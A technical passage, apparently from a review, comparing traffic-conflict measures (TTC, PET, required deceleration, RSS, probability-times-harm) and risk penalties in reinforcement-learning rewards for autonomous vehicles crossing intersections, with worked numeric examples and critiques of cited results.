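Here the PET is about 0.23 s. PET needs no assumption about speed if an observer records the two times as they happen, but it depends on the size of the zone. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of these measures, gives 3.5 m by 3.5 m as the area a typical turning vehicle occupies. With a zone of that size, the same encounter has a PET of 0.46 s.

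The circles do not touch in this case either. Their centres are closest after 3.28 s, when they are 9.5 m apart, well above the 5.39 m needed for contact. *RAP* (2022), a paper on planning with risk-aware forecasts, points out that even when two points never meet, the solutions of the quadratic contain the time of closest approach and the distance at that time. It turns these into a cost function that is high only when both are small.

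A designer can also enlarge the circles. *Addressing crash-imminent situations caused by human driven vehicle errors* (2021) replaces the sum of the radii with a single safety distance and deliberately sets it high. With a distance of 10 m, the near miss has a TTC of 3.09 s, which is now the time until the cars come within 10 m of each other. Passing traffic therefore causes more false alarms.

One can estimate PET before the encounter ends by predicting both times. At constant speed, the predicted PET is 0.23 s in the near miss and 2.5 − 3.1 = −0.6 s in the original example, where the negative sign means that both cars will be in the zone together. These values stay the same throughout the approach unless a car changes speed, so they do not measure how soon the encounter will happen. Westhofen and colleagues describe a version that multiplies the difference between two predicted arrival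 times by their sum, which gives less weight to encounters that are still far off.

Predicted PET is also less sensitive than TTC to small errors in position. If the crossing car starts 32.7 m from the zone, the cars touch after 2.89 s. If it starts 32.9 m away, they miss each other and TTC is infinite. The same 20 cm difference changes predicted PET by only 0.017 s.

### Required deceleration

TTC leaves out how hard the ego would have to brake. The deceleration needed to stop short of the zone is

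a = v² / 2d

where v is the ego's speed and d its distance to the zone. In the worked example it doubles from 2.5 to 5 m/s² in the first second and doubles again in the next half second. TTC falls by the same amount each second during the approach, while required deceleration rises faster and faster as the options run out.

The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking available. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², it is 0.31 at the start, 0.63 after 1 s and 1.25 after 1.5 s. It reaches 1 at 1.375 s, and above 1 braking alone can no longer stop the car in time.

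The formula v²/2d ignores the other car, so it gives 2.5 m/s² at the start of the near miss too, and would give the same if the crossing road were empty. Westhofen and colleagues define required deceleration as the gentlest braking that avoids the predicted collision. At the start of the worked example, their measure is slightly lower, 2.4 m/s², because the ego only has to slow down enough for the other car to leave the zone first. In the near miss it is zero, because no collision is predicted.

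Westhofen and colleagues used expert judgement to choose measures for an unprotected left turn. They discarded TTC and its variants because simple forecasts of that manoeuvre often contain no collision. They kept 14 measures, including required deceleration and predicted PET. But required deceleration, as they define it, has the same weakness as TTC when the forecast assumes constant speed.

### The worst-case distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

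A car that follows another closely at the same speed has an infinite TTC, although it would crash if the car in front braked hard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, sets a minimum distance for such cases. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect. Meanwhile the rear car accelerates for a response time ρ before it brakes, and then does so only moderately. The safe distance in metres is

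d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are again the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the acceleration during the response time, b is the rear car's braking and B the front car's.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these parameters to regulators. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², two cars driving at 10 m/s need a gap of

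5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 6.25 = 14.1 m

At 10 m they would therefore be too close under RSS.

For crossing routes, the RSS rule depends on which car has priority. The distance is safe if the car without priority could accelerate for the response time, then brake moderately and still stop before the other car's route. In the worked example, the ego has priority under the Californian rule, so the crossing car has to be able to stop. It needs 27.4 m and has 30 m, so the situation is safe under RSS, although the cars will collide in 2.5 s if neither brakes. The crossing car loses this margin after 0.2 s. If the crossing car had priority instead, the ego would need 20.4 m but have only 20 m, so it would fail the test. RSS then falls back on other conditions, one of which covers cases where both cars may have to brake.

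One of the four rules behind RSS is that right of way "is given not taken", so an approaching driver with priority must still brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough distance.

The RSS danger flag has only two values, so it cannot rank situations by how dangerous they are. Westhofen and colleagues also cite work showing that RSS misses some cases on slopes and varying road surfaces and does not account for perception errors.

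### Collision probability times harm

None of these measures says how bad the collision would be. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, a method for training a planner with several safety constraints, define risk as the probability of a collision times its harm. They calculate the probability from TTC:

P = (1 − TTC/τ)² if TTC is at most τ, and 0 otherwise

with τ = 1.5 s. The harm is the change in the ego's velocity during the crash:

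H = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

where m₁ and v₁ are now the ego's mass and speed, m₂ and v₂ are the other vehicle's, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. For two equally heavy cars that meet at a right angle in the worked example, H is 7.8 m/s. If the other vehicle is ten times as heavy, it is 14.2 m/s.

P is not a probability in the usual sense. With the zone-based TTC, P is zero for the first second of the worked example. It is still only 6% at 1.375 s, when TTC is 1.125 s and the ego has its last chance to stop. If the ego misses that chance, a collision is certain unless the other driver reacts. Lian and colleagues do not derive the formula from crash data, and they tested their method in CARLA at an intersection with traffic lights.

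The harm term is also a simplification. Westhofen and colleagues cite a model in which the probability of a fatal crash rises with the fourth power of the change in velocity H, as (H/31.74)⁴. Under this model, the probability is about 0.4% for the equally heavy car and 4% for the heavy vehicle. H is less than twice as high for the heavy vehicle, so a risk measure that uses H directly gives too little weight to the deadliest crashes.

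Other measures estimate the probability of a collision by simulating many possible futures and adding up those that end in one. Their accuracy depends on how well the simulation represents other drivers.

The table compares the measures, using constant-speed forecasts and equally heavy cars. The RSS row applies the priority test to the crossing car.

| Measure | Start, other car at 30 m | After 1 s | After 1.5 s | Start, other car at 40 m |
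|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, points | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| TTC, conflict zone | 2.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | infinite |
| TTC, tight circles | 2.51 s | 1.51 s | 1.01 s | infinite |
| TTC, outlines | 2.67 s | 1.67 s | 1.17 s | infinite |
| Predicted PET | −0.6 s | −0.6 s | −0.6 s | 0.23 s |
| Deceleration to stop | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| RSS test | safe | fails | fails | safe |
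| Probability × harm | 0 | 0 | 0.87 m/s | 0 |

### Yielding, accelerating and hidden drivers

Suppose the crossing driver in the original example yields by braking at 2.4 m/s², just enough to stop at the edge of the zone. The zone-based TTC falls from 2.5 s to 1.9 s during the first 1.2 s, because it is calculated at each moment as if the driver were about to stop braking. Then it jumps to infinity, since even at constant speed the car would now arrive after the ego has left. After 1 s the ego would still need to brake at 5 m/s² to stop, so an ego that relied on the zone-based TTC would brake hard for a driver who was already yielding.

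Including the other car's current deceleration in the forecast solves this problem. Modified TTC, one of the variants Salah and colleagues list, accounts for acceleration this way. But the 2021 paper on crash-imminent situations warns that accurate accelerations are hard to obtain in practice. A forecast that assumes continued braking also misses the danger if the driver releases the brake.

In the near miss, the greater danger is that the other driver speeds up. If they accelerate at 2 m/s² from the start, the cars touch after 2.83 s. TTC based on the cars' outlines and constant speed remains infinite until 1.8 s. By then the ego is 4 m from the other car's path and would have to brake at 12.5 m/s² to stop short of it. The ego could still avoid the crash by accelerating at 1.3 m/s², but required deceleration covers only braking.

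A worst-case forecast shows the danger much earlier. Kamran and colleagues consider the ego safe if it can either stop before the zone or leave it before the other car could arrive. To test the second option, they assume the ego accelerates at 1.5 m/s² and the other car at 2 m/s². If we ignore their speed limits, the time gap at the start of the near miss is 0.12 s. They treat gaps below 0.1 s as unsafe and only gaps above 3 s as fully safe.

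A worst-case forecast also makes ordinary traffic look dangerous. For a gap of 3 s, the other car would have to start about 98 m from the zone. Kamran and colleagues avoid some of this excess caution by counting the ego vehicle as safe if it either can stop comfortably or has a large enough gap. Westhofen and colleagues rejected the worst-case version of TTC for their left turn because it could not distinguish harmless passing from close encounters.

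If the other car is hidden behind a building, none of these measures can be computed, because the car's position and speed are unknown. Kamran and colleagues instead assume that a car is at the edge of the visible part of the lane, driving at the speed limit. If the ego can see 25 m of the crossing lane and the limit is 50 km/h, such a car would arrive in 1.8 s. The ego needs 3.1 s to clear the zone at constant speed, so it has to be ready to stop. To cross without slowing down, it would have to see at least 43 m of the lane. The measure gives the same warning if the hidden part of the lane is empty, which is reasonable because the ego can't know that it is empty.

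### What a car can calculate while driving

Salah and colleagues sort the measures by when their values become known. A car can calculate TTC, required deceleration and predicted PET during the approach, because they need only current positions and motion plus a forecast. It can also calculate the RSS distance and Lian and colleagues' risk during the approach.

Observed PET is known only when the second car enters the zone, 3.33 s into the near miss. It can help engineers rate a junction or evaluate a controller after a test, but it cannot warn the ego about that encounter. A reward based on it would also come after the agent's decisions, much like a crash penalty. An intermediate measure, available once the first car has left the zone, combines that car's actual exit time with the second car's predicted arrival. In the near miss, it gives a warning of only 0.23 s.

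Some measures summarize a whole encounter. Time-exposed TTC measures how long TTC stayed below a threshold, and time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below it was. If neither driver reacts in the worked example and the threshold is 1.5 s, the exposure lasts 1.5 s, from one second into the approach until the collision. These totals can distinguish a brief dip from a long dangerous approach, which the minimum TTC alone cannot do.

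Even a measure that is available in time depends on good sensor data. Salah and colleagues warn that a tracking system can score well on standard tests and still lose track of cars just when two drivers are negotiating who goes first. Filtering smooths the data, but a filter that needs later measurements adds a delay. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.2 s puts the ego 2 m closer to the zone than the delayed data show. At 1 s into the worked example, this raises the deceleration needed to stop from 5 to 6.25 m/s².

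### Where the thresholds come from

Counting conflicts or triggering a warning requires a threshold. Salah and colleagues report that 1.5 s is common for TTC. The 2024 study of traffic signals uses 1.5 s for human drivers and 0.5 s for automated vehicles, so an automated vehicle can have fewer recorded conflicts than a human driver even if both drive identically. In the worked example, the zone-based TTC reaches 0.5 s just as the ego enters the conflict zone, when it is too late for braking to keep it out.

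At a fixed TTC threshold, a car also has to brake harder the faster it is going. To stop for a stationary obstacle, a car traveling at speed v has to decelerate at v/(2 × TTC). With a TTC of 1.5 s, this is 3.3 m/s² at 10 m/s but 6.7 m/s² at 20 m/s, which is close to an emergency stop.

Thresholds for PET vary even more. Salah and colleagues report values of up to 6 s. In the yielding example above, the crossing car takes 5 s to reach the edge of the zone, 1.9 s after the ego has left. If the crossing car then drives on immediately, PET is 1.9 s, and a 6 s threshold would classify this ordinary yielding as a conflict.

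Some thresholds are based on how people react. One measure is the time left before a driver must brake to avoid a collision. Westhofen and colleagues found studies that used a threshold of 1 s for this measure, based on human reaction time, and one in which people judged 0.6 s to be critical. Another study used 0.4 s to decide whether braking was still an option. Automated vehicles do not share human reaction times, so these values may not suit them.

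A brake threat number of 1 has a clearer basis because it marks a physical limit. Calculating the number still requires an estimate of the available grip, and a car that waits until the number reaches 1 has no margin left.

There is little evidence for particular thresholds. Westhofen and colleagues found no suitable evidence on many of the properties they assessed, including whether tested thresholds exist, and often relied on their own judgement. *PRISA* (2026), which describes a lidar system for monitoring intersections, cites validation studies in which simulated conflicts correlated with recorded crashes at intersections with traffic lights. This correlation supports counting conflicts, but it does not show that 1.5 s is a better threshold than 1 s or 2 s, or that the same threshold works at intersections without traffic lights.

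Another method estimates the crash rate from how often increasingly close encounters occur. Extreme value theory fits a statistical distribution to the most dangerous observations and extends it to a TTC of zero, which is a collision. Salah and colleagues describe a study that applied this method to data that autonomous vehicles collected in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution describes crashes that are rare or missing in the data.

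Another approach is to combine measures. *HERMES* (2026), a paper on predicting conflicts at intersections with traffic lights, reports that the evidence increasingly favours this over a single threshold. Westhofen and colleagues give an example that counts required acceleration only when the time-weighted version of predicted PET is below 3 s². Calculated from the times at which the cars' centres reach the crossing point, this value is 2.2 s² at the start of the worked example, so the required acceleration counts. In the near miss it is 7.9 s², so the combined measure is zero. If neither car changes speed, the value first falls below 3 s² at 1.96 s, when the ego is 40 cm from the zone.

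## Penalizing risk during the approach

The simplest risk penalty is a hand-written formula based on the cars' positions and speeds. Kamran and colleagues published an early one for intersections in 2020 and knew of no previous work that had included risk in the reward. In 2025, Abouelazm and colleagues tested a more elaborate formula and reported collision rates with and without it.

### Stop in time or leave in time

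Every half second, Kamran and colleagues' agent chooses between stopping, driving at 1 m/s and driving at 5 m/s. A separate controller carries out the choice. The reward for each decision is

R = 0.8 × R_risk + 0.2 × v/5

where v is the ego's speed in m/s and R_risk lies between −1 (fully unsafe) and 0 (fully safe).

For each other car, R_risk scores the ego's two ways of being safe, stopping before the conflict zone or leaving it in time. The safe-stop condition scores 0 if a full stop now would end before the stop line, and −1 if it would end less than 10 cm short of the zone or inside it. The safe-leave condition depends on the worst-case time gap g between the ego leaving the zone and the other car reaching it. It scores 0 above 3 s and −1 below 0.1 s. In between, the score is

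R_leave = −((3 − g)/2.9)²

A gap of 1 s gives −(2/2.9)², or about −0.48. Because of the square, the penalty grows faster as the gap shrinks: it is 0.12 at 2 s and 0.74 at 0.5 s. (The paper's equation for g subtracts the two times in the opposite order from its text. These values follow the text.)

For each car, only the better of the two scores counts. If both conditions had to hold, every crossing would incur a penalty, since a car can no longer stop before the zone once it has passed the edge. Across all cars, the worst score counts, because a wide gap to one car does not prevent a collision with another. An average would understate the danger, since one fully unsafe car and four safe ones would give only −0.2.

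The weights determine how much risk the agent should accept for speed. Driving at 5 m/s without risk earns 0.2 points per decision, and standing behind the stop line earns nothing. If the ego vehicle can no longer stop and has a gap of 1 s, driving at 5 m/s scores 0.8 × (−0.48) + 0.2 = −0.18. The risk and speed terms cancel at a gap of 1.55 s. Above that gap, which is well below the 3 s that counts as fully safe, crossing at full speed scores higher than waiting for a single decision. The formula has no separate term for a crash.

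Unlike a collision-only penalty, the formula penalizes the narrow pass in the worked example, in which the ego accelerates and clears the zone 17 ms before the other car arrives. After about 1 s, the ego can no longer stop in time by braking at 8 m/s², and its gap is below 0.1 s. The risk term then deducts 0.8 points at each of the next three decisions. It deducts nothing if the ego instead brakes gently and stops at the line, so the agent can learn the difference without crashing.

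The penalty starts earlier when the safe-stop condition assumes weaker braking. Suppose the stop line is 2 m before the zone and the ego vehicle holds 10 m/s. With an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s², the penalty starts after 1.175 s, only 0.2 s before the point of no return. With 4 m/s², it starts after 0.55 s and reaches its maximum at 0.74 s, although hard braking could still prevent the collision for another 0.6 s.

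### Creeping instead of stopping late

Kamran and colleagues trained the agent for more than 5,000 episodes at an unsignalized intersection in CARLA. The number of other cars varied, and an obstacle of random size blocked part of the view. They compared the agent with a DQN that had the same network but a conventional reward of −2 for a collision, +1 for a successful crossing and −0.00001 per step otherwise. That reward barely penalizes waiting, but driving still scores higher than never moving as long as fewer than one crossing in three ends in a crash.

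Both agents learned to cross successfully most of the time. The risk-aware agent's success rate rose smoothly during training, while the collision-only agent's fluctuated more, which Kamran and colleagues attribute to its sparse rewards. They report success rates only in graphs, which show the direction of the difference more clearly than its size.

The two agents chose the fast action about equally often, but the collision-only agent crept less and stopped more. It usually drove fast towards intersections with a blocked view, then stopped suddenly when a collision was close. The risk-aware agent slowed to 1 m/s in such places. In this case, the proactive training signal did produce earlier caution.

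Kamran and colleagues then ran four separate tests that were harder than training. They added more traffic in the first, moved the obstacle very close to the intersection in the second, added random errors to the measured speeds in the third, and cut the sensor range from 70 m to 40 m in the fourth. The risk-aware agent had a higher success rate than the collision-only agent in these tests.

They also compared the learned agent with a rule-based policy that uses the same two conditions. This policy predicts the worst case 2 s ahead for each action and picks the fastest action that is fully safe. Any negative score rules an action out, so the ego must be able to stop before the line or have a gap of more than 3 s. With a sensor range of 40 m, the policy found no action except stopping, and it failed. If the speed limit is 50 km/h, an unseen car just outside that range could arrive in 2.9 s,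 so the worst-case prediction never allows a gap of more than 3 s. The learned agent kept driving because it could accept a small risk penalty in exchange for speed, so it crossed in situations that its reward formula rated as less than fully safe.

The comparison between the two learned agents does not isolate the effect of the risk term, because the risk-aware reward function also rewards speed at every decision, while the conventional one gives almost no feedback before the end of the episode. Some of the smoother learning could come from the speed reward.

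### A hierarchy of driving goals

Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a harder task. It drives from a camera image and a lidar scan instead of a list of cars, and it chooses a sideways offset from the lane centre as well as a target speed. A planner turns these two choices into a path. Their reward arranges the goals of driving in levels with different weights:

| Level | What counts | Weight |
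|---|---|---|
| End of the trip | Reaching the goal, colliding, leaving the road | 50 |
| Traffic rules | Any violation | 1 |
| Progress | Distance covered towards the goal | 1 |
| Risk | Clearance and motion of the most dangerous road user | 1 |
| Driving style | Keeping to 4 m/s and to the lane centre | 0.25 |
| Comfort | Acceleration, steering rate and jerk | 0.0625 |

Rulebooks rank the rules of driving by priority, often with progress last. Abouelazm and colleagues adapt this idea but give progress the same priority as risk, because an agent that gets little reward for progress may learn to stand still forever.

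When a trip ends, only the top level counts. The agent loses between 25 and 50 points for a collision, depending on the ego's speed, and 50 for leaving the road. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal, or 25 if the car is too far from the lane centre. A collision at 4 m/s loses it about 42 points. With that penalty and the full 50 points for success, and counting only these final rewards, driving scores higher than never moving unless the agent collides on more than about 55% of its trips. The risk level is meant to offset this tolerance of crashes.

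One half of the risk penalty depends on clearance. Abouelazm and colleagues calculate it from a risk field shaped like an ellipse around the vehicles:

P = [((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^p_y + 1]⁻⁴

Here dₓ and d_y are the lengthwise and sideways distances between the two vehicles' centres, and cₓ and c_y are the distances at which the vehicles would touch. The desired clearances are rₓ = 2 m and r_y = 0.5 m. The exponents pₓ and p_y are 2 or 4 depending on the kind of encounter, and both are 4 for crossing vehicles.

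For a car straight ahead in the same lane, the penalty P is 1 at contact, 0.78 at a clearance of 1 m, 0.06 at 2 m and less than 0.001 at 3 m. These values treat a negative clearance as zero. The two cars overlap completely in the sideways direction, so the printed formula would otherwise give a car 1 m ahead almost no penalty.

The other half depends on how the vehicles move. For a car in the same lane, the desired clearance is no longer fixed at 2 m but follows the worst-case distance of RSS. With the paper's settings, two cars that both drive at 4 m/s need 4.7 m. For crossing cars, the formula uses the TTC between circles around the vehicles:

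P = −log₁₀(TTC/7)

P is zero when TTC is above 7 s and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 s. With a constant-speed forecast, P is 0.45 at the start of the worked example, 0.67 after 1 s and 0.84 after 1.5 s. Abouelazm and colleagues assume that both cars accelerate towards each other, which raises these values.

This penalty therefore starts much earlier than Kamran and colleagues' penalty, which is still zero after 1 s if the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². This penalty also does not depend on whether the ego vehicle can stop, so a vehicle that is already braking to give way still incurs it.

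The penalty is small compared with the reward for progress, though. At 4 m/s, the agent earns 0.67 points per step for progress. The motion half of the penalty has a weight of 0.5, so it deducts only 0.22 points at a TTC of 2.5 s and 0.42 at 1 s. A single step of driving towards a crossing car still scores above zero until the cars are very close. The penalty works by lowering the score of the riskier of two ways to proceed, and by adding up over many steps. Kamran and colleagues instead gave risk four times the weight of speed.

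### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Abouelazm and colleagues trained DQN agents at seven unsignalized junctions in CARLA and tested them at three others. One agent was trained with the complete reward and another with the same reward minus the risk term. The comparison is cleaner than Kamran and colleagues' because only the risk term differs. Traffic density is the number of cars and obstacles as a share of the maximum the scenario allows.

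| Share of test trips | Density 0.5 | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, no risk penalty | 35.5% | 53.9% | 62.7% |
| Collision, risk penalty | 19.6% | 30.5% | 38.8% |
| Off the road, no risk penalty | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Off the road, risk penalty | 7.3% | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| Success, no risk penalty | 64.0% | 45.5% | 36.3% |
| Success, risk penalty | 73.1% | 60.6% | 48.4% |

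The abstract reports that collision rates fell by 21% on average, but this figure is the mean of three percentage-point drops (15.9, 23.4 and 23.9). In relative terms, the rates fell by about 42%.

The agent did not achieve this by driving much more slowly. With the risk penalty, its average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 m/s at the lowest density and fell from 2.91 to 2.78 m/s at the highest.

But it left the road far more often. On average, collisions fell by 21 percentage points while departures from the road rose by 9.5, so the share of trips that ended in either fell by only 11.5 points. Abouelazm and colleagues call the increase in departures at high density a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the trip. The reward weights probably explain the increase. In a lane 3.5 m wide, driving 1 m off centre reduces the reward by about 0.04 per step, while the risk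 penalty can reach 1. The car can therefore reduce risk with little loss of reward by moving aside, until it runs off the road. Kamran and colleagues' agent could not move aside because it controlled only its speed.

In the densest traffic, the agent with the risk penalty still collided on almost two in five trips. A third agent, which lacked the style and comfort levels as well as the risk level, collided on 61.9% of trips there, about as often as the agent that lacked only the risk level. Xie and Liu's DQN collided far less often, but probably mainly because its task was much simpler. The results suggest that the risk penalty improves the agent, but the agent is not close to safe with or without it.

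### Ranking risk above progress

Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) do not state how many times they trained each agent, which matters because two training runs with the same reward can produce agents that drive quite differently. In a follow-up, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) show how large the differences can be. They trained each agent three times from different random starting points, again at unsignalized junctions in CARLA, and included the risk term in every agent's reward.

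The 2026 baseline adds up all the reward terms, as in 2025, but estimates the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. It collided on 24.8%, 47.2% and 53.8% of trips at the three densities, with standard deviations of 8, 15 and 16 percentage points across training runs and repeated tests. The reductions reported in 2025 were 16 to 24 points, so chance could account for part of them if they came from a single run per reward. All the 2026 agents had the risk term, so these tests do not show what it contributes.

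Leaving the road seems avoidable, since the baseline left it on at most 2.6% of trips despite its risk penalty. The newer reward ranks lane keeping above progress instead of below it, which may explain the difference.

Abouelazm and colleagues (2026) mainly tested an alternative to combining the goals in a weighted sum, where enough progress can make up for any amount of risk. Their agent keeps a separate estimate for each goal and considers the goals in order: safety (collisions and leaving the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. At each level, it drops the actions that are clearly worse than another remaining action. Lower-ranked goals only affect the choice among the actions that are left.

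A strict ranking would make the car too cautious, since a tiny gain in clearance would outweigh any amount of progress. The agent therefore treats two actions as equal if their scores for a goal differ by no more than a tolerance. Suppose three actions score −0.1, −0.2 and −0.4 for risk. With a tolerance of 0.2, the agent drops the third action and uses the lower-ranked goals to choose between the other two. With a tolerance of 0.4, it keeps all three and may choose the riskiest if that action makes the most progress.

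With a tolerance of 0.2, the collision rates were 17.5%, 31.4% and 35.3%, on average 14 percentage points lower than with the weighted sum. The standard deviations also fell, to between 3 and 5 points. With a tolerance of 0.4, most of the benefit disappeared in the densest traffic, where the agent collided on 51.2% of trips. An agent that kept separate estimates but chose actions by their plain average did worse than the weighted sum at every density, with collision rates of 40% to 62%. With the same risk formula, collision rates can therefore vary widely depending on how the agent weighs risk against its other goals.

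### Distance, time and barrier penalties compared

These experiments show the effect of adding or reweighting one risk formula. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) compares three formulas at a simulated four-way intersection with several lanes. The cars are small models with a top speed of 1 m/s. All of them use learned policies and share their positions and speeds, so no car has to predict a human driver's behavior.

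One formula penalizes closeness to other cars, and another penalizes a low time to collision (TTC), calculated assuming constant speed. The new formula uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety margin that must not fall below zero. The margin h between two cars is the distance between circles that cover them. The penalty is zero as long as the expected change in h over the next step, plus an allowance that grows with h, is not negative. Cars can therefore approach each other without penalty, but only slowly once the margin is small.

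Suppose the allowance is a tenth of the margin, and two cars are 10 m apart and closing at 12 m/s. In a step of 0.1 s, the margin would shrink by 1.2 m, which exceeds the 1 m allowance by 0.2 m and incurs a penalty. If both cars brake at 4 m/s², the margin shrinks by 4 cm less, and the penalty decreases in that same step. Braking does not immediately change the distance or the constant-speed TTC, so penalties based on them reflect it only in later steps. The agent therefore gets earlier feedback from the barrier penalty about which action helped.

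Xu and Alrifaee trained policies with a range of settings for each formula and scored them over 60 s of traffic. A policy earned one point for each car that reached its exit and lost one for each collision, with a further deduction for harsh driving.

| Penalty | Mean score over all settings | Standard deviation over settings | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| TTC | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
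| Control barrier function | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |

With well-chosen settings, time-to-collision (TTC) performed almost as well as the barrier function. The barrier function's main advantage was that it worked with every setting tested, while many settings of the other two led to negative scores.

Part of this advantage may come from how the agents were penalized for approaching the edges of the road, rather than other cars. The distance and TTC agents both used a distance-based road penalty with its own threshold, and both did best with the smallest road threshold tested. The barrier agent used barrier functions for both other cars and the road. Poor settings of the road penalty could therefore have lowered the averages of the other two agents. The best TTC threshold was 6 s, the longest tested, so a longer one might have scored higher.

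Xu and Alrifaee do not report collisions separately, so a score of 8.5 could mean nine exits without a collision, or 15 exits and six collisions, with half a point deducted for harsh driving in each case. They also report how strongly a safety filter would have had to correct each policy's actions. At the best settings, this measure was 1.3% for the barrier penalty, 1.9% for TTC and 10.0% for distance. The filter is based on control barrier functions, so the measure favours a policy trained on the same condition.

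All three formulas average the penalty over the other cars, whereas Kamran and colleagues count only the worst penalty. With ten other cars, averaging reduces the maximum penalty for one car to a tenth of its value, and averaging again with the penalties for the two road edges reduces it to a thirtieth. The agent then loses 0.03 points per step for an imminent collision but earns up to 0.1 for driving at full speed. The training reward includes no penalty for the collision itself, although a collision sends both cars back to an entrance.

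*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025) reports collision rates for a similar comparison at a roundabout in CARLA. An agent labelled "No-Safe" collided on 21.75% of trips, compared with 12.5% for an agent with a distance penalty, 10.25% for one with a time-to-collision penalty, and 3% for one with a penalty based on how much the vehicles' predicted paths overlap. The share of successful trips rose in the same order, from 78% to 81%, 88.25% and 94%, so the safer agents did not avoid collisions simply by staying out of the roundabout.

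## What the agent observes and how it can forecast danger

A risk penalty can only improve how an agent responds to what it observes. If a dangerous situation and a harmless one produce the same observation, the policy treats them alike, however large the penalty is.

Suppose the ego in the worked example observes only positions and speeds, and the other car is 24.3 m from the conflict zone, driving at 10.8 m/s. At constant speed, it enters the zone after 2.25 s. But the yielding driver, who brakes at 2.4 m/s² and stops at the edge of the zone, has the same position and speed half a second into the approach. The agent cannot distinguish the two drivers from this observation, so a larger penalty makes it brake more often for both. It also needs the car's acceleration or an earlier observation. Over 0.1 s, the yielding driver slows by only 0.24 m/s, which measurement noise can hide. Over 0.5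 s, the change is 1.2 m/s, but the ego covers 5 m in that time.

The state that Dong and Guo use has a gap of this kind. It represents the inside of the junction as 80 blocks and records the speed of the car in each block, or zero if the block is empty, so a stopped car looks the same as empty road in this part of the state. During training, the simulation counted any car that slowed below 0.1 m/s inside the junction as a collision and removed it, so the agent had little chance to learn about stopped cars. In the tests, the simulation left such cars in place.

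### Describing the junction

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2017) describes its system as the first to use deep Q-networks (DQNs) for intersections. The system divides the area around the ego vehicle into a grid and records the heading and speed of the car in each occupied cell. One version uses 5 by 11 cells to cover an area 20 m deep and 180 m wide, so each cell is about 16 m long in the direction of crossing traffic. A car moving at 12 m/s can therefore stay in the same cell for about 1.4 s. Isele and colleagues attribute the few collisions at intersections with a clear view mainly to the coarse grid.

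A policy that observes its surroundings as a grid also performs worse on road layouts it did not train on. Isele and colleagues trained an agent to turn right, and it succeeded in 99.0% of right turns, but in only 70.1% of left turns across two lanes and 58.7% of attempts to cross a six-lane road.

Kamran and colleagues, who penalized risk at occluded intersections, organized the observation by lane instead, describing each car by its speed and its distance to the conflict zone. A car 30 m from the zone at 12 m/s then has the same description regardless of the junction's width or the angle between the roads. This should help a policy transfer to new layouts, although the policy still has to learn how long it takes to clear a longer zone.

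### Inferring what another driver intends

*SIGN-MAPPO* (Fan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) infers what human drivers intend from their recent motion. For each human-driven car, a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, receives ten numbers per step, including speed, acceleration, distance to the stop line, waiting time and how often the driver has hesitated. The network estimates whether the driver tends to move or wait, whether the car will enter the junction within 1 s, and whether the driver is aggressive. The policy, which repeatedly chooses whether each automated car stops or goes, receives these estimates as inputs.

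In the main simulation, which had equal shares of hesitant, ordinary and aggressive human drivers, the collision rate was 0.10%. Fan and colleagues report that intent prediction contributed to this result. The full system also includes a rule-based check that changes "go" to "stop" when it detects a conflict, so the learned policy alone did not produce the low rate.

A horizon of 1 s is short for a moving car. If the stop line in the worked example is 2 m before the conflict zone, the other car crosses the line after 2.33 s. A correct forecast of whether it will enter within 1 s therefore changes from no to yes at 1.33 s, 0.04 s before the ego's last chance to stop. The estimates of the driver's style and tendency to move can help earlier, because they do not depend on the car being about to enter.

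An agent can also rely too much on such a forecast. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, found that intent predictions made simulated cars faster, but fewer arrived safely when the agent treated the predictions as certain. They therefore make the agent's value estimates more pessimistic when the forecast is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the forecast's entropy, which is zero when one intention has a probability of 100% and grows as the probabilities become more equal. The agent then assumes the worst set of probabilities whose distance from the forecast is no greater than the entropy.

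For example, suppose driving on is worth 1 point if the other driver yields and −10 if they do not, while waiting is worth 0. With a 95% forecast of yielding, driving on is worth 0.45 points on average, which is better than waiting. The entropy of this forecast is 0.20, so the method moves 20 percentage points of probability from yielding to not yielding. The value of driving on falls to −1.7, and the agent waits. With a 99% forecast, the entropy is only 0.06, and the value of driving on is still 0.27 after the adjustment.

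Cheng and colleagues used this method to reduce collisions while keeping most of the gain in speed, but they tested it on multi-lane roads, not at intersections. The protection also depends on how accurately the forecaster estimates its uncertainty, because the method barely corrects a wrong forecast made with 99% confidence.

### Threat measures as inputs

A designer can also calculate a threat measure and supply it as an input. Fan and colleagues include the time during which two cars are predicted to occupy the same conflict region:

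overlap = min(exit times) − max(entry times)

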